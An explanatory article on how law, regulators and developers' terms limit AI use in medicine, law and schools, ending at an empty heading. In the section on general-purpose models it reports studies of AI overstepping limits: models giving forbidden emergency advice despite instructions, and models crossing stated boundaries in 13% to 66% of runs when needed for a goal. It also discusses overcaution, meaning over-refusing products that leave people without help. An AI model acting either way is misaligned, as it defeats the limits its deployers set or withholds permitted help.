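# Limits on the use of AI in health care, law and education

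## What does it mean to set limits on where AI may be used?

Limits on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) are rules about which tasks people may hand to an AI system, and on what conditions. Legislators and regulators set some. Hospitals, law firms, courts, schools and universities set others for their own staff and students, and the companies that build AI systems add more through their terms of use and the design of their products. For example, a hospital might let its doctors use AI to write up their notes but not to choose a treatment, and a school might let teachers use it to draft comments on an essay but not to decide the mark.

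The company that builds an AI model or product is its developer (called a "provider" in European Union law). The organisation or professional that uses the system on real cases, such as a clinic or a solicitor, is the deployer. A developer can state an intended purpose for its system, meaning the task, users, affected people and setting it is offered for. In some fields, especially medicine, the law attaches duties to that statement.

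### High-stakes uses

Most uses of AI need few limits because mistakes do little harm. Someone can fix a clumsy draft of a staff newsletter in ten minutes. A use is high-stakes when its errors are serious, are hard to reverse or notice, and affect someone who did not choose the tool.

A single AI product can make some errors that are more serious than others. In February 2026 the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency held a workshop on AI in medical devices. According to its *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, participants contrasted mistakes in summarising a patient's allergies with other summarising mistakes, and noted that a low error rate can still put many patients at risk once a product is widely used. A tool that makes one dangerous mistake in 10,000 consultations will make 100 in a million. A doctor who has seen a few hundred good notes has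 learned very little about how often bad ones occur.

Some errors look like correct work. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* gives the example of software that mistakes a patient's hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis. The resulting note is fluent and plausible, so the next doctor to read it has no reason to doubt it. Models can also produce fabricated output, often called hallucination, which is false content presented as fact. Anyone can expose an invented court case by looking it up, but an invented symptom in a consultation note is harder to catch because it can be checked only against the recording and the memories of the patient and clinician.

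Patients, clients and pupils usually have no say in which AI tool a professional uses, and may not know that the professional is using one. They bear most of the risk while the professional saves time, which is a good reason not to leave the choice entirely to the professional.

### The five parts of a limit

A rule such as "no AI in diagnosis" leaves a great deal open. The MHRA's workshop report describes the intended purpose of a medical device as the manufacturer's claims about its function, its target users, its clinical context and the way its outputs should influence decisions. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, also count the identification of everyone a system affects, directly or indirectly, as part of setting its scope. Put together, these give a limit five parts. For an ambient scribe, a product that records a consultation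 and turns it into text, a clinic might fill them in like this:

- the task: producing a written transcript of the conversation;
- the user: a doctor or nurse who was in the room and knows how to correct the transcript;
- the people affected: patients whose speech the product transcribes reliably, which NHS England warns may not include everyone with a regional accent or a speech disorder;
- the setting: routine appointments in a general practice;
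- the authority of the output: information only, which the clinician corrects before it enters the patient's record.

An AI output can have one of four levels of authority. It can be information, which a person uses as they see fit; a recommendation, which a person may accept or reject; a decision, which settles the matter; or an action, which carries the decision out. A series of product updates can move the same AI scribe from the lowest level to the highest. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives worked examples of nearly every step, with a ruling on whether each version counts as a medical device in Great Britain.

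An AI scribe that only transcribes, for a clinician to review, is not a medical device. Nor is one that drafts a discharge summary or letter, even if it uses details from the patient's record, provided that it adds no new information to influence the clinician's decisions. Drafting is still slightly riskier than transcribing, because a letter leaves out details that a transcript should include. The MHRA treats a scribe as a medical device if it analyses the conversation and test results and suggests diagnoses, even though a clinician still reviews the suggestions. In the MHRA's example, the software shows little or none of its reasoning, so the clinician has to rely on the output. A scribe is also a medical device if it moves from recommending to acting, by saving its own notes to the record, working out which follow-up tests the patient needs and ordering them without anyone's confirmation.

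The boundary can be hard to see from the output alone. Abridge, an American company that makes an AI scribe, explains in its *Product Pulse* that the software turns a clinician's spoken intentions into draft orders for medication, laboratory tests, imaging and referrals. Such a draft records a decision the clinician has already voiced. A tool that chose the tests itself could produce an identical draft, but the clinician would then be approving the tool's judgement.

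Human review separates a recommendation from a decision. A qualified person with authority to change the output checks it before it takes effect. NHS England tells health organisations to ensure that users review and approve an AI scribe's outputs before any further action. This safeguard can weaken even if the rules stay the same. Participants at the MHRA workshop described a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians find a scribe accurate and therefore stop checking its notes. Automation bias is researchers' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. When people stop checking, the output becomes a decision in practice, even if the rules still treat it as a recommendation.

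The user, the people affected and the setting matter even when the software stays the same. The MHRA notes that even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis when a device is for lay users rather than clinicians, presumably because lay users are less able to judge it. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is ordinary lifestyle advice, but the workshop's participants thought it could be medical advice when given to someone on obesity medication. In guidance from 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treated decision-support software for emergencies as a medical device because an emergency leaves no time to examine the basis of a recommendation.

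Off-label use is the use of a product for a purpose, population or setting outside its intended purpose. The term comes from medicine, where the practice long predates AI. The MHRA's *Off-label use of a medical device* lists cases that went wrong, including one in which someone put a cannula designed for veins into an artery and a piece of it was left in the patient. Off-label use is not always a mistake. The MHRA accepts that sometimes no suitable device exists, and in those cases it expects the clinician to assess and document the risk, take precautions and tell the patient. If the patient is harmed, the clinician or the employer may have to pay damages.

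Off-label use is risky mainly because it goes beyond what the system has been validated for. Validation means testing whether a system performs well enough for a stated use, on the people and in the setting concerned, so evidence for one use may not apply to another. If a laboratory has no alternative to running a test on a type of sample that the manufacturer does not recommend, the MHRA holds the laboratory responsible and says it should have strong data of its own. Similarly, a clinic that validated an AI scribe on routine appointments with adults knows little about how it will perform in a noisy emergency department.

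Limits also shift gradually through scope creep, in which a system spreads to tasks, people or decisions for which nobody approved it. Vendors make this easy by adding functions to their products. Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, launched an AI scribe in February 2026 that can already suggest orders, and one of its vice presidents told MedTech Dive that the company aims to make it "an active assistant in the room". Abridge has expanded from documentation to decision support, and Fierce Healthcare's *Abridge expands AI decision support to more clinicians* reported that more than 300 health systems had adopted the new function since April 2026. A hospital can widen its limit openly by examining such a function and approving it. Scope creep has occurred if the hospital approved only a transcriber and finds two years later that its doctors are taking diagnostic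 suggestions from it.

### Narrow products and general-purpose models

The design of some AI products limits what they can do. A program that looks for fractures takes an X-ray image and returns a marked image, so it cannot give legal advice. But the design limits only the task. The program will also process a child's X-ray, even if its developer validated it only on adults, so limits on which patients it is used for, and in what setting, still depend on the user.

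A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, will attempt almost any task described to it in words. According to the MHRA, AI scribes increasingly run on such models and may sometimes act outside their intended purpose, whether or not the user asks them to. NHS England adds that clinicians who type free-text instructions into a scribe, perhaps only to change the style of a note, may get prompts to take action or feedback on their own performance.

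A developer can try to replace the missing limit with standing instructions that tell the model what it may and may not do. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested this approach on two 2024 models, GPT-4 and Llama-3. They told each model that it was a support tool without FDA authorisation as a device, and that it must not give specific diagnoses or treatment directives, especially in time-critical cases. When asked about preventive care, both models ended up within the limit. When asked about emergencies such as cardiac arrest, sepsis and anaphylaxis, GPT-4 gave forbidden advice in 100% of its responses and Llama-3 in 52%. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance did not change the overall rates.

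All of that advice was clinically appropriate, so a model can break its limit and still be right, and in an emergency a bystander might be glad that it did. But some of the advice, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, was suitable only for a trained clinician, and in those cases the limit on the user matters more than whether the answer is correct. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) counts any advice beyond a feature's declared function as out of scope, even when the information is technically correct. Nobody has validated the system for that task, so one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct.

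Later models obey limits much better, at least when the breach is obvious. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave models 21 jobs, each with written instructions on what to answer and what to refuse, and then asked them 3,351 plainly unrelated exam questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 99.9% of these, GPT-5 98.4% and Claude Opus 4.1 95.1%. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and older model, refused 7.9%. Newer models have since replaced all of them. The test was also easy in one respect, because a mathematics question is clearly outside the job of a medical scheduling assistant. An AI scribe would find it harder to recognise that a request for a diagnosis is off limits, because the request is closely related to its job. Obedience also depends on whether the limit blocks the model's goal. *ScopeBench* (2026), a pilot study in security testing, estimated that eight models crossed a stated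 boundary in 13% to 66% of runs when they could not reach their goal without doing so.

A general-purpose model can stay within a set scope, but only to the extent that it follows instructions. A deployer has to measure how reliably it does so, whereas the buyer of a fracture detector can take for granted that the detector stays within its scope.

One objection is that none of this is new. *Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach*, a commentary on European device law, points out that many devices and medicines can do more than their makers intend, and that regulators and clinicians have long dealt with off-label use. This precedent shows that medicine can tolerate a gap between what a product can do and what it is for. But a cannula goes into an artery only if somebody puts it there, whereas a general-purpose model can itself produce off-label output, in the same confident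 prose as everything else, for a user who does not know they have gone beyond the model's intended purpose.

### Relying too much and relying too little

People can go wrong with automation even when they stay within the limits on its use. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, who studied how people interact with automated systems, named the main errors, and their terms are still in use.

Misuse, in their sense, is relying on automation so much that people fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions. The word does not imply bad intent or a broken rule. A doctor who signs an approved AI scribe's notes without reading them is misusing it, while a specialist who uses a product off-label and checks every output may not be. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system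 malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene.

Disuse is relying on automation too little. Lee and See give the example of paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits. Parasuraman and Riley traced much disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers ignore how rare the condition being detected is. Suppose that 1 patient in 1,000 has a condition, and that an alarm catches every case but also sounds for 5% of healthy patients. Among 1,000 patients, about 50 of the 51 alarms will be false. Staff who learn to ignore the alarm will usually be right, but they will miss the one patient who has the condition. An organisation that forbids a tool that would have done more good than harm makes the same error for all its staff. The loss is easy to overlook because incident reports don't record the diagnoses that the tool would have caught.

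Abuse, the third term, means that designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it. Those people are left to do whatever the machine doesn't do. A clinic abuses automation if it buys an AI scribe, shortens every appointment by the minutes saved and leaves no time for review. Some of its doctors will then sign notes unread, and others will switch the scribe off after the first bad mistake. Parasuraman and Riley warned that abuse can promote both misuse, as with the unread notes, and disuse, as with the doctors who switch the scribe off.

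A limit that is too strict can push people toward AI that has no such limit. Participants at the MHRA workshop wanted manufacturers to build firm restrictions into medical AI products, because a disclaimer offers little protection. But they also recognized that users might lose interest in a product that refused too many of their questions, and turn to a general-purpose model without those restrictions.

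## Who sets the limits, and where do they now lie?

In late 2026 no single authority decides where a professional may use AI. Suppose a clinical psychologist in Chicago wants an AI system to suggest treatment plans. Federal device law governs which systems companies may sell her, and an Illinois statute governs how she may use them. The developer of the underlying model has terms of use, and her clinic probably has its own policy. These rules can conflict, so a use that state law allows can still break the developer's terms, and vice versa.

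### What the FDA regulates

American device law mainly binds the companies that make medical products, and reaches the doctors who use them only indirectly. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, unless Congress has exempted it. The exemptions date from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The statute, as printed in govinfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, exempts software for billing and scheduling, for encouraging a healthy lifestyle and for storing patient records. It also exempts some clinical decision support, which is software that helps a health professional decide what to do about a patient. To qualify, a software function must meet all four of these criteria:

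1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
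4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The government can withdraw the exemption from a function that it finds reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must first publish a proposed order and allow at least 30 days for comment.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The first depends on the kind of data the software uses. Software that analyses a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a device, because the FDA treats the stream as a pattern, whereas a single glucose result is medical information. Software may work from a radiologist's written report without losing the exemption, but not from the scan. A photograph taken for some other reason becomes a medical image once software analyses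 it for a medical purpose. A chatbot sold to doctors could therefore be exempt if it uses only their verbal descriptions of a rash, but become a device if its maker adds a feature that analyses photographs of the rash.

The third criterion caused the most trouble. In guidance from 2022, the FDA held that exempt software had to offer a list of options, and that a single specific recommendation made it a device. Covington, an American law firm, points out that developers then seemed to need a list even when only one treatment made clinical sense. On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced that guidance, and on 29 January it reissued the new version with a minor correction. If only one option is clinically appropriate, and the software meets all the other criteria, the agency will now exercise enforcement discretion, meaning that it does not intend to enforce the device rules. Its examples come with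 near neighbours that it still means to oversee:

| Subject | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still oversees the software as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours |
| Infection | Recommends a particular antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
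| Back pain | Picks a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Picks a pathway for acute pain after an injury |
| Radiology reports | Summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis | Analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Lung transplants | Estimates the risk of death within 90 days and a year | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements |

In each row, the data the software uses or the urgency of the decision puts it in the right-hand column, regardless of its accuracy. A program that reads scans is a device however accurate it is, while a mediocre program that recommends antibiotics from a list of symptoms may not be subject to oversight.

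The FDA's new guidance changes less than its commissioner, Marty Makary, suggested when he presented it as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Covington notes that the agency has not changed its interpretation of the statute. Software that gives a single specific answer still fails the third criterion, but the FDA has said it will not enforce device requirements against some of it. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* calls the revision "a bit confusing" for this reason. The guidance does not bind the agency, so a later commissioner could withdraw the concession without going to Congress. The guidance also does not define "clinically appropriate", and a developer who misjudges what qualifies is selling an unauthorised device.

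Time-critical software, such as an alarm for sepsis or stroke, remains outside the exemption and is still a device. The 2022 guidance excluded it under the third criterion, and the new guidance excludes it under the fourth. The FDA connects this exclusion to automation bias, which it says grows when people must act urgently. It distinguishes two kinds of error: following incorrect advice, and failing to act because the software gave no prompt.

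The fourth criterion may be the hardest for AI products to meet. The FDA recommends that makers use the software or its labelling to explain, in language the user can follow, who the intended user and patients are, what inputs the software needs, and how they developed and tested the algorithm. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data about the patient. In one of the agency's examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It still counts as a device because its maker does not adequately disclose which information the tool takes from the record, how the cases divide by site, breast density or ethnicity, or which variables drove the recommendation. Most general-purpose models would have similar gaps, since their developers rarely describe the training data in that detail. A model can write a persuasive rationale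 for its advice, but that rationale may not be the real basis of the advice.

The exemption covers only software for health professionals. The FDA considers software that gives such recommendations to patients or their carers a device, although under other policies it leaves some low-risk products alone. Covington notes that the January guidance announced nothing new on health chatbots or symptom checkers for the public, and does not discuss AI directly.

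The FDA took up generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, in August with a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes its central idea, a grid that rates risk by how independently the software operates, from only informing to acting on its own, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The grid resembles the levels of authority in the previous section and is a sensible way to rank products once they are classed as devices. But the paper does not settle which functions are devices, or how much evidence would be needed for each part of the grid. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty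 before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

Comments closed on 19 October. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA plans to draft advice on generative AI over the coming year. Final rules could take much longer. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the key guidance years later. For now, American hospitals often have to use criteria that Congress wrote in 2016 to work out whether a chatbot for their doctors is a medical device.

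### How far American doctors may go off-label

American doctors have wide freedom to use a lawfully marketed device for purposes other than those the FDA authorized. Under a 1997 provision of federal device law, the FDA's powers do not limit or interfere with a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer such a device for any condition, provided the practitioner has a legitimate relationship with the patient. If the FDA has cleared a fracture detector for adults, a doctor may lawfully run it on a ten-year-old's X-ray.

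The manufacturer, by contrast, may not promote the detector for children without going back to the FDA. But under the agency's rules, a company's knowledge that doctors are using its cleared device off-label does not by itself give the device a new intended use. A manufacturer can therefore watch off-label use spread for years without having to produce evidence for it, as long as it does not encourage that use.

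The FDA lets doctors use products off-label, but they still answer to courts and hospitals. A patient harmed by an off-label use can sue for malpractice, and the court will ask whether a reasonably careful doctor would have done the same. A hospital can also forbid off-label uses that federal law allows. The FDA has long advised doctors who go off-label to be well informed about the product, rely on firm scientific reasoning and sound medical evidence, and keep records of its use and effects. This advice is hard to follow with AI. A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label can often find published trials in similar patients, but there may be no published test of a particular version of a fracture detector on children.

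General-purpose models fit this scheme badly. If a chatbot's developer does not offer it for a medical purpose, it may not be a device, in which case it has no approved use to depart from and the 1997 provision neither protects nor restricts a doctor who asks it about a patient. The limits then come from malpractice law, privacy law, the employer's policy and the developer's terms. If the chatbot is a device that its maker should have submitted to the FDA but did not, the provision does not protect the doctor, because the device is not legally marketed.

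### American state law

States license doctors, therapists and lawyers, and some have used that power to limit the use of AI. Illinois went furthest in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and for supporting tasks such as preparing notes. They need the client's written consent to record or transcribe a session for AI to process.

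The Act also bars therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect their emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan, but only if the therapist reviews and approves it. The state can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. The Act does not cover religious counselling, peer support, or self-help material that is not presented as therapy.

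Human review therefore makes only some uses of AI lawful in Illinois. The Chicago psychologist may have AI suggest treatment plans if she approves each one, but she may not let a chatbot hold therapeutic conversations between appointments, even if she reads every transcript and however strong the evidence that it helps. This protects clients from untested therapy chatbots, but it also rules out tested ones, even for people who cannot find or afford a human therapist. The Act largely does not cover people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot, since the developer can say that it does not offer therapy.

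Other states have set narrower limits. Since January 2025, California health insurers may deny care as medically unnecessary only if a licensed physician or another competent health professional, rather than an algorithm, makes the decision. In 2025, Nevada barred companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care, and barred public schools from using AI to do a counsellor's or psychologist's work on pupils' mental health. Apart from laws like these, American schools and universities mostly set their own rules.

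Legal advice from AI raises the old question of who is practising law. States forbid people to practise without a licence, but their definitions of legal practice differ and are often circular. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) quotes Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, as saying that the practice of law is often simply what lawyers do. It also recalls two precedents. In 1967 a court convicted a non-lawyer for publishing a bestselling book of advice on estate planning, but the conviction was later overturned on free-speech grounds. In 2014 the South Carolina Supreme Court found that LegalZoom, a website that prepares legal documents, was not practising law, because it helped customers fill out forms from their own answers. A chatbot that reads a tenant's lease and recommends withholding the rent does much more than fill in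 forms, and each state will have to decide whether to pursue anyone for it. Lawyers who use AI for their own clients remain bound by their ordinary professional duties.

### The EU's AI Act

In the European Union, a single law, the AI Act, covers AI in all these fields. It entered into force in August 2024. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most of the Act's obligations apply only to high-risk systems, and that a system can become high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU safety laws already regulate. Or its intended use may fall within one of eight areas listed in an annex to the Act.

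Under the EU's AI Act as adopted in 2024, AI medical devices are high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess them, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The Act also lists as high-risk the systems that triage emergency patients, sort emergency calls or set prices for health insurance, and those that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for health services.

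In education, the list covers systems that decide on admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education a person should receive, or monitor tests for cheating. In justice, it covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. It does not cover the same program in a law firm, because the firm is not a judicial authority. It also excludes purely administrative court work, such as removing names from judgments.

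A system in a listed area can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or improves work a person has already finished. The exemption never applies to systems that profile individuals. A program that corrects the grammar of a teacher's comments would probably be exempt, but one that predicts from a pupil's record how far she is likely to progress would not, because it profiles her.

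The Act places most duties on the provider, its word for the developer. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, test it, design it so that people can oversee it, and supply instructions for use. The deployer's central duty is to follow those instructions. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor how the system performs, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and stop using the system. The Act contains no general licence for professional judgement like the one American doctors have.

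A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The last case matters most for general-purpose models. Suppose a school subscribes to one for writing letters to parents and then uses it to mark final examinations. On the plain wording of the Act, the school has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one and takes on the provider's duties of risk management, documentation and formal assessment, which few schools could carry out. It is less clear whether a single teacher who pastes essays into the chatbot has changed the system's purpose or merely misused it.

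When a deployer becomes the provider, the original developer normally has to cooperate and hand over the technical information the new provider needs. The developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use can therefore leave a school with all of a developer's obligations but without the technical information it needs to meet them.

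Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on assumptions that suit older software better: that someone can say at the outset what a system is for, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each duty belongs to a clearly identified party. They doubt that these assumptions hold for AI agents, which plan and act on their own over many steps. An AI office assistant that can read email, search files and fill in forms has no obvious intended purpose narrower than "office work", and may be used for tasks in a listed area within an afternoon.

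None of these duties yet applies to high-risk systems. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed areas, but Gardhouse and colleagues report that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for the listed areas and the later one for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Council of the EU gave its final approval to the delay in June 2026. Until the duties apply, a deployer that ignores a provider's instructions breaks no rule of the AI Act, though it may break other rules.

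Several other rules already apply. Since February 2025 the Act has banned certain uses, including systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. Older laws on medical devices and data protection also remain in force, and the data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects. A European school that uses AI to mark examinations is therefore already subject to some laws, but the rules written for its case are still a year away.

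Even when the duties begin, the value of following the instructions will depend on how useful the instructions are. If the manufacturer has not said which patients or users a product is for, a hospital cannot stay within the product's limits, and it is hard to say whether a particular use is off-label or who should be held responsible for it.

### What the developers' terms allow

Developers of general-purpose models set limits by contract, and these apply wherever the developer does business. Two rules in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, matter most for the professions. The first bars customers from building or offering AI tools that give others tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The second bars them from automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including medicine, law and education, without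 human review. OpenAI also forbids academic dishonesty and any suggestion that the AI holds professional credentials.

Both rules differ from the October 2025 version, which prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without the involvement of a licensed professional, according to Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*. Bloomberg Government reported that ChatGPT would still draft a contract on request under that version, and that some lawyers were wrong to think it would stop giving legal advice. The new wording is aimed at people who build or offer tools for others. A tenant who asks ChatGPT about her own lease does not seem to break it, but a company that sells tenants a lease-advice bot with no lawyer involved does.

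The other rule has become broader. In 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* barred the "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The new text covers actions, which explicitly include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or access to essential services. The broader wording suits models that do more than answer questions. An AI agent that files a court document or sends off a prescription takes a step that is hard to undo, and may do so without deciding anything. OpenAI does not say in the rule who must review these actions or what the reviewer needs to know.

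Individual ChatGPT users outside Europe have also agreed to a second, stricter document, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026). When output concerns a particular person, they may not use it in ways that could affect that person legally or materially. This rules out using it for educational, legal or medical decisions about the person, and the document makes no exception for human review. A teacher who uses a personal account to help settle a pupil's final mark appears to break this contract, however carefully she checks the result. If her school has a business account, different terms apply and the same work may be allowed, though few teachers are likely to know this.

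The November 2026 version of the *Usage Policy* from Anthropic, which makes Claude, lists eleven high-risk areas. They include medical advice, legal advice, access to health care, credit, housing, employment and public benefits. In education, the list covers admissions, findings of misconduct, and the marking of exams (other than multiple-choice tests) that decide graduation, admission or a professional licence, but it does not include weekly homework.

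Customers who use Claude to make recommendations in these areas must meet two conditions. First, a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. A qualified person has the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence if the law requires one. Second, the person who receives the advice, or is the subject of the decision, must be told that AI helped produce it. The conditions do not apply to general information, explanations of a diagnosis that a professional has already given, or internal research and drafting. A law firm may therefore have Claude summarise cases without telling the client, but if Claude recommends what the client should do, a lawyer must review the advice and the client must be told about the AI.

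In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic said these conditions applied only to outputs that consumers see, not to dealings between businesses. The current policy applies them to anyone who uses Anthropic's products for a high-risk recommendation. An insurer's refusal of a claim affects a consumer even if she never sees the software's recommendation to refuse it.

Anthropic waives prior review for some decisions that wholly favour the person concerned. Where the law permits, Claude may on its own pay an insurance claim, approve cover for care that a clinician has ordered, or grant a public benefit, but only in full and without conditions. The reason is presumably that a mistaken approval costs the insurer or the state some money, whereas a mistaken refusal can leave a patient untreated, and that patients gain from a quick approval. Few other rules in this field take account of the harm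 of making people wait for a human. However, reviewers then see only proposed refusals and partial approvals, and if they come to trust the system's judgement on those, review will protect people less where they need it most.

The EU's list and the two developers' policies treat the same uses differently:

| Use of AI | EU AI Act, once its high-risk duties apply | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
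| Marking essays in a final school examination | High-risk | Human review | Qualified review and disclosure |
| Marking weekly homework | High-risk if it evaluates learning outcomes | Human review if it materially affects the pupil | Not a listed area |
| Recommending the outcome of a civil case to a judge | High-risk | Human review | Qualified review and disclosure |
| Recommending a criminal sentence to a judge | High-risk | Human review, and OpenAI's approval if the use counts as law enforcement | Prohibited |
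| Approving in full the care that a doctor has ordered | High-risk if a public authority is judging eligibility | Human review | No prior review |

A court or hospital that changes its supplier may therefore have to change its procedures too, even though the task and the risk to the people affected are the same. Suppliers can also change their terms quickly. OpenAI announced its current rules on 21 October 2026, a month before they took effect.

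### Do developers' terms protect people or shift the blame?

One view is that these terms are mainly meant to protect the company. Brenda Leong, a lawyer whom Bloomberg Government interviewed about OpenAI's 2025 wording, thought the intention was to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as possible. OpenAI said at the time that it had not changed how its models behave. If a company forbids a use that its product still serves, the ban mainly changes who is at fault. Oliver Roberts, another lawyer, said that if a user accused a company of malpractice, the company could countersue the user for breaking the terms. He was unsure whether the terms would succeed as a defence.

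OpenAI's *Terms of Use* also support this view. They provide the service "as is", at the user's sole risk, and, to the extent the law allows, cap the company's total liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid in the previous 12 months. A business that uses the service under these terms must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over that use. So if a small clinic's staff put patients' questions to ChatGPT under these terms and a patient is harmed, the clinic may have to pay for both its own mistake and OpenAI's defence.

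The argument on the other side is that a developer sees the text that goes into its model but usually can't tell whether a doctor read the answer before it reached the patient. Only the deployer can arrange that review, so it makes sense to give the deployer the duty. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, said after the 2025 change that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would go on helping people to understand legal and health information. A model that refused all such questions would reduce the company's risk somewhat but leave many people with no help. Both companies also say that they monitor for violations and can cut off a customer's access, which gives the terms some force. The terms already apply, unlike the EU's high-risk duties, and they cover American schools, where few laws on AI apply.

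Some of Anthropic's terms clearly do more than protect the company. The requirement that patients and clients be told about the AI does little to reduce Anthropic's liability, but it lets people ask who checked the advice. The definition of a qualified reviewer gives a hospital's compliance officer a standard to hold colleagues to. But a patient is not a party to the contract between the developer and the clinic, so she usually cannot enforce the promise of human review, and she may never learn of it. The terms help her only if the clinic follows them or the developer notices that it does not.

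Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals asked the FDA, in response to its discussion paper, to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. The groups argue that the companies making the devices are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is persuasive for faults in the model itself, which a family doctor has no way to find, but less so when a doctor uses a tool on patients it was never meant for.

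Many medical products run on a general-purpose model that another firm built, so "the maker" may also be two companies. In the FDA's discussion paper, the company that sells the finished device is responsible for evaluating it. According to Covington, the agency has suggested that model developers could voluntarily file information about their models with it, which device makers could then cite in their own applications. It has also asked how device makers could detect and respond to changes in a model they do not control. If the model's developer disclaims medical use and files nothing, the device maker has to vouch for a model it can test only from outside.

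People with no professional to help them are in the weakest position. Roberts expected the 2025 terms to hurt mainly those who represent themselves in court, since they would keep using ChatGPT for legal advice whatever the terms said. The November 2026 wording makes it harder to accuse them of breaking the usage policy, but if someone loses a home after following bad advice from a free account, the contract may still limit the claim to $100.

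## How can an organisation decide whether to allow a use?

A use that the law and the developer's terms permit can still do more harm than good, so a hospital, law firm or school has to judge it for itself. That means describing the use exactly, working out what would happen without it, and estimating the harm from errors. If the use still looks worthwhile, the organisation can decide what would make it stop, then test the use on local cases and release it gradually.

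### Describing the use and the alternative

"Using AI for letters" is too vague to evaluate, but a clinic can make it specific enough to test by stating the five parts of a limit (task, user, people affected, setting and authority of the output). For example, it might propose that an AI system draft letters telling adult patients how to take their medicines after a routine appointment, and that the doctor who saw the patient correct each draft before it is sent. If the system later writes to children's parents, or sends letters without a doctor's approval, that is a different use and needs its own decision.

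The clinic then has to ask what these patients would get without the AI. The doctor might write the letter the same day, or two weeks late, or nobody might write one. Many people would never have seen a careful professional with plenty of time, so comparing an AI system with one can be misleading. A legal advice charity that turns away half its callers should compare a chatbot with a lawyer for the callers its lawyers can help, and with no advice for the rest.

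Sometimes the best alternative is a different way of using AI. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) cites a 2024 synthesis of experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. So a clinic whose doctors do better with AI than without it may not have found the best arrangement, because the AI alone may do better still on some narrow tasks and the doctor alone on others.

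### How many errors get through

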